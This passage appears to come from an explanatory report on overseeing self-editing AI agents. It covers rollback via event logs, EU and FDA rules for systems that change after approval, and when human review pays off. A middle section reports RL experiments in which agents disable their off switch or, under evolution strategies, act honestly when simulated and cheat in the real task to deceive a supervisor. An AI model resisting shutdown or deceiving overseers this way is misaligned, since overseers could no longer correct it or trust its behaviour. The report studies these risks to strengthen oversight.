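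A reviewer can't tell any of this from the sentence alone, because the effect depends on which questions come in, how the model interprets "prefer" and what the other nodes do. An edit can also make further edits possible. Reviewers should therefore see both the changed text and how the agent behaves with and without the edit, preferably over a long series of tasks.

### How to go back

To undo an edit, people need to know exactly what the agent was like before it. This can be difficult if the agent keeps its rules in code, its memories in a database and its log somewhere else. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework released in May 2026 that makes the log the main record. The system can add events to the log but never rewrite them. Each event records what happened, when, which component did it and which earlier event, if any, triggered it. A program works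 out the agent's current state by replaying the events in order, a method known as event sourcing.

A change to the agent's rules is also an event. If event 412 adds the edge from Check to Solve, an engineer can recover the earlier agent by replaying events 1 to 411. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so ActiveGraph reproduces the original run by storing every response from a model or tool and reusing it when the same request comes up in a replay.

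In strict mode, the agent's components run again while the program compares each new event with the recorded one. It reports the first event that differs, which shows the engineer where the new rule began to affect the run. But that event may not be the important one. If the edit adds a word to Solve's prompt, the first difference will be the prompt itself, and the first harmful answer may come much later.

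An engineer can also fork a run by copying its events up to a chosen point and continuing under a different rule. If the change is at step 150 of a 200-step run, the agent repeats only the steps from that point on, and the program then lists how the two runs differ. Because the model's responses vary, several forks with the edit and several without it, all with fresh responses, would give better evidence than a single comparison.

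Nakajima demonstrated ActiveGraph on an investment-research program that studied three companies. ActiveGraph recorded 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeated runs produced identical logs. All the responses came from prepared files. Nakajima did not test ActiveGraph on an agent that edits itself, so the demonstration shows that the recording works but not that it makes self-editing safer. Replay also gets slower as the log grows, because the system cannot start from a saved midpoint.

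Replay can't recall an email or restore a customer's deleted file. Undoing one edit may not repair the agent either. Suppose edit 12 was harmful, the agent wrote notes while it was active, and edit 15 relied on those notes. Removing edit 12 leaves the notes and edit 15 in place. Chen and colleagues warn that blocking a harmful event is different from repairing its cause, and that a repair must cover every place the cause could act again.

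The log can help people find whatever came from the bad edit, but they may miss something. It is safer to restore the whole agent as it was after edit 11 and then retest the later edits one by one. This is slower and may temporarily remove some good edits.

### What agents learn from being interrupted

Interrupting an agent can affect what it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose chosen actions a supervisor could replace with others. They compared four learning methods, which differ in how they value an action's consequences. Q-learning and a method called Empirical Sarsa move their estimate of an action's value towards these targets:

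$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Empirical Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{actual}})$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next situation and *Q* is the estimated value of an action there. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take its best action next, even if the supervisor always blocks that action. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so it learns to assign low value to situations in which overrides reduce its reward. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. The fourth method, evolution strategies, tries variants of the whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward with overrides in effect.

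Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in three small simulated worlds. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made its later moves unreliable. In the third, the agent could do a task for real or in a simulation. Cheating earned 3 points in the real task and 1 in the simulation, while honest work earned 2 and 0. Before the real task, the supervisor simulated the agent's policy. If the policy cheated, the supervisor stopped the agent, and the agent lost 3 points.

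| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour in the third world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Is honest when simulated, then cheats in the real task |

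The methods that ignored overrides left the off switch alone, but they failed to avoid damage to themselves. In the third environment, evolution strategies earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable there despite their low scores, because their open cheating showed the supervisor that the rewards were faulty.

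These agents could not rewrite the supervisor or their own learning method, and none was a language model, so the results don't predict what the research agent would do. But they suggest caution about archive searches, which, like evolution strategies, rank whole controllers by their results. If interruptions lower the score, such a search may favour controllers that hide their mistakes from supervisors. When people stop a run for routine maintenance, they should repeat the task instead of giving the run a low score. When they stop it for bad behaviour, they should record a safety failure and test for the same behaviour when the agent has no sign that anyone is watching.

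An agent that can edit itself could also lose a helpful indifference to overrides. Q-learning makes an agent indifferent to them, but the agent might replace Q-learning with a method that scores better. The learning method should therefore be in the fixed core, together with the code that carries out overrides.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators also face systems that change after assessment. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

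The exemption may not clearly cover structural edits. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says the exemption covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, but it also gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. A new edge from Check to Solve could arguably count as either an automatic adaptation or a new architecture. A group of companies that adopted the Act early complains in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that the definition of a substantial modification is still vague.

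The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the law of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act. Systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. AI in products covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

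The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each. The 2024 version says that a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, and that the manufacturer should set in advance the criteria for accepting a change.

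A plan can't allow whatever changes the agent thinks of. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes an FDA draft's recommendation that a plan include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

The ordinary research agent would probably fall outside both sets of rules. But suppose a company turns it into a medical device that helps doctors diagnose skin diseases. Search finds similar cases, Solve suggests a diagnosis and Check compares it with medical guidelines. The approved plan lets the agent change how many cases Search returns, within a range of 5 to 50, and add an edge from Check to Solve, with up to three retries. Each edit must pass a fixed set of tests. The company also included the plan in its EU documentation, and the EU assessment covered it.

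| Edit | Inside the plan? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns 30 cases instead of 20 | Yes | The agent may make the edit if it passes the tests |
| Check sends failed drafts back to Solve, up to three times | Yes | The same, if the EU accepts that this counts as learning |
| Check sends them back up to ten times | No | People must decide whether it needs a new review |
| Solve rewrites its own instructions | No | New reviews if it could significantly affect safety in the US or compliance in the EU |
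| The agent starts to recommend treatments | No | New reviews in both places, because its purpose has changed |

The fixed core could enforce such a plan by blocking every edit outside it, and supervisors could check the log to see whether the agent had kept to it. But the agent then couldn't make the unexpected edits that an open-ended search might discover.

The FDA's rules also offer a precaution against slow decline. Makers can get some devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to existing ones. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. Whoever is responsible for a self-editing agent can likewise compare each new version with the one that people first approved. Otherwise, 20 edits that each lower accuracy by an acceptable half a point could together lower it by 10 points.

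### When review is worth the delay

Review takes people's time and delays useful edits. It is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,H > c + g\,d$$

where *p* is the chance that an edit which passed the automatic tests is still harmful, *q* is the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem, and *H* is the cost of the harm. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *g* is the edit's expected benefit per day and *d* is the number of days it has to wait.

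Suppose the research agent answers 200 questions a day and an edit would raise its accuracy by one percentage point, giving two more correct answers a day. If each is worth $10, delaying the edit two days for review costs $40, and an $80 review brings the total to $120. If one edit in 100 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, review stops one harmful edit in every 200 edits, so it pays only when the harm would cost more than $24,000. A clumsy rewording of Solve's instructions probably wouldn't do that much damage before someone noticed, but a new email tool that sent confidential notes to strangers easily could.

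Waiting for review slows an agent more when each edit builds on the last. An agent that could make an edit every hour would make 48 in two days, but only one if each review took two days. People can avoid some of this delay by reviewing only the edits that pass the automatic tests. AIDE², for example, had seven rewrites accepted in eight days, so a person would have had less than one a day to review. The agent could also keep working on a separate copy with no access to real users, though it would lose some of that work if the reviewer rejected an early edit.

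The hardest number to estimate is *q*, because nobody knows how many harmful edits the reviewers have missed. The person responsible can measure it by occasionally slipping deliberately harmful edits into the queue, with the installer set to block them, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch almost none, they need better evidence about what each edit does, or the agent needs tighter limits on what it may change.
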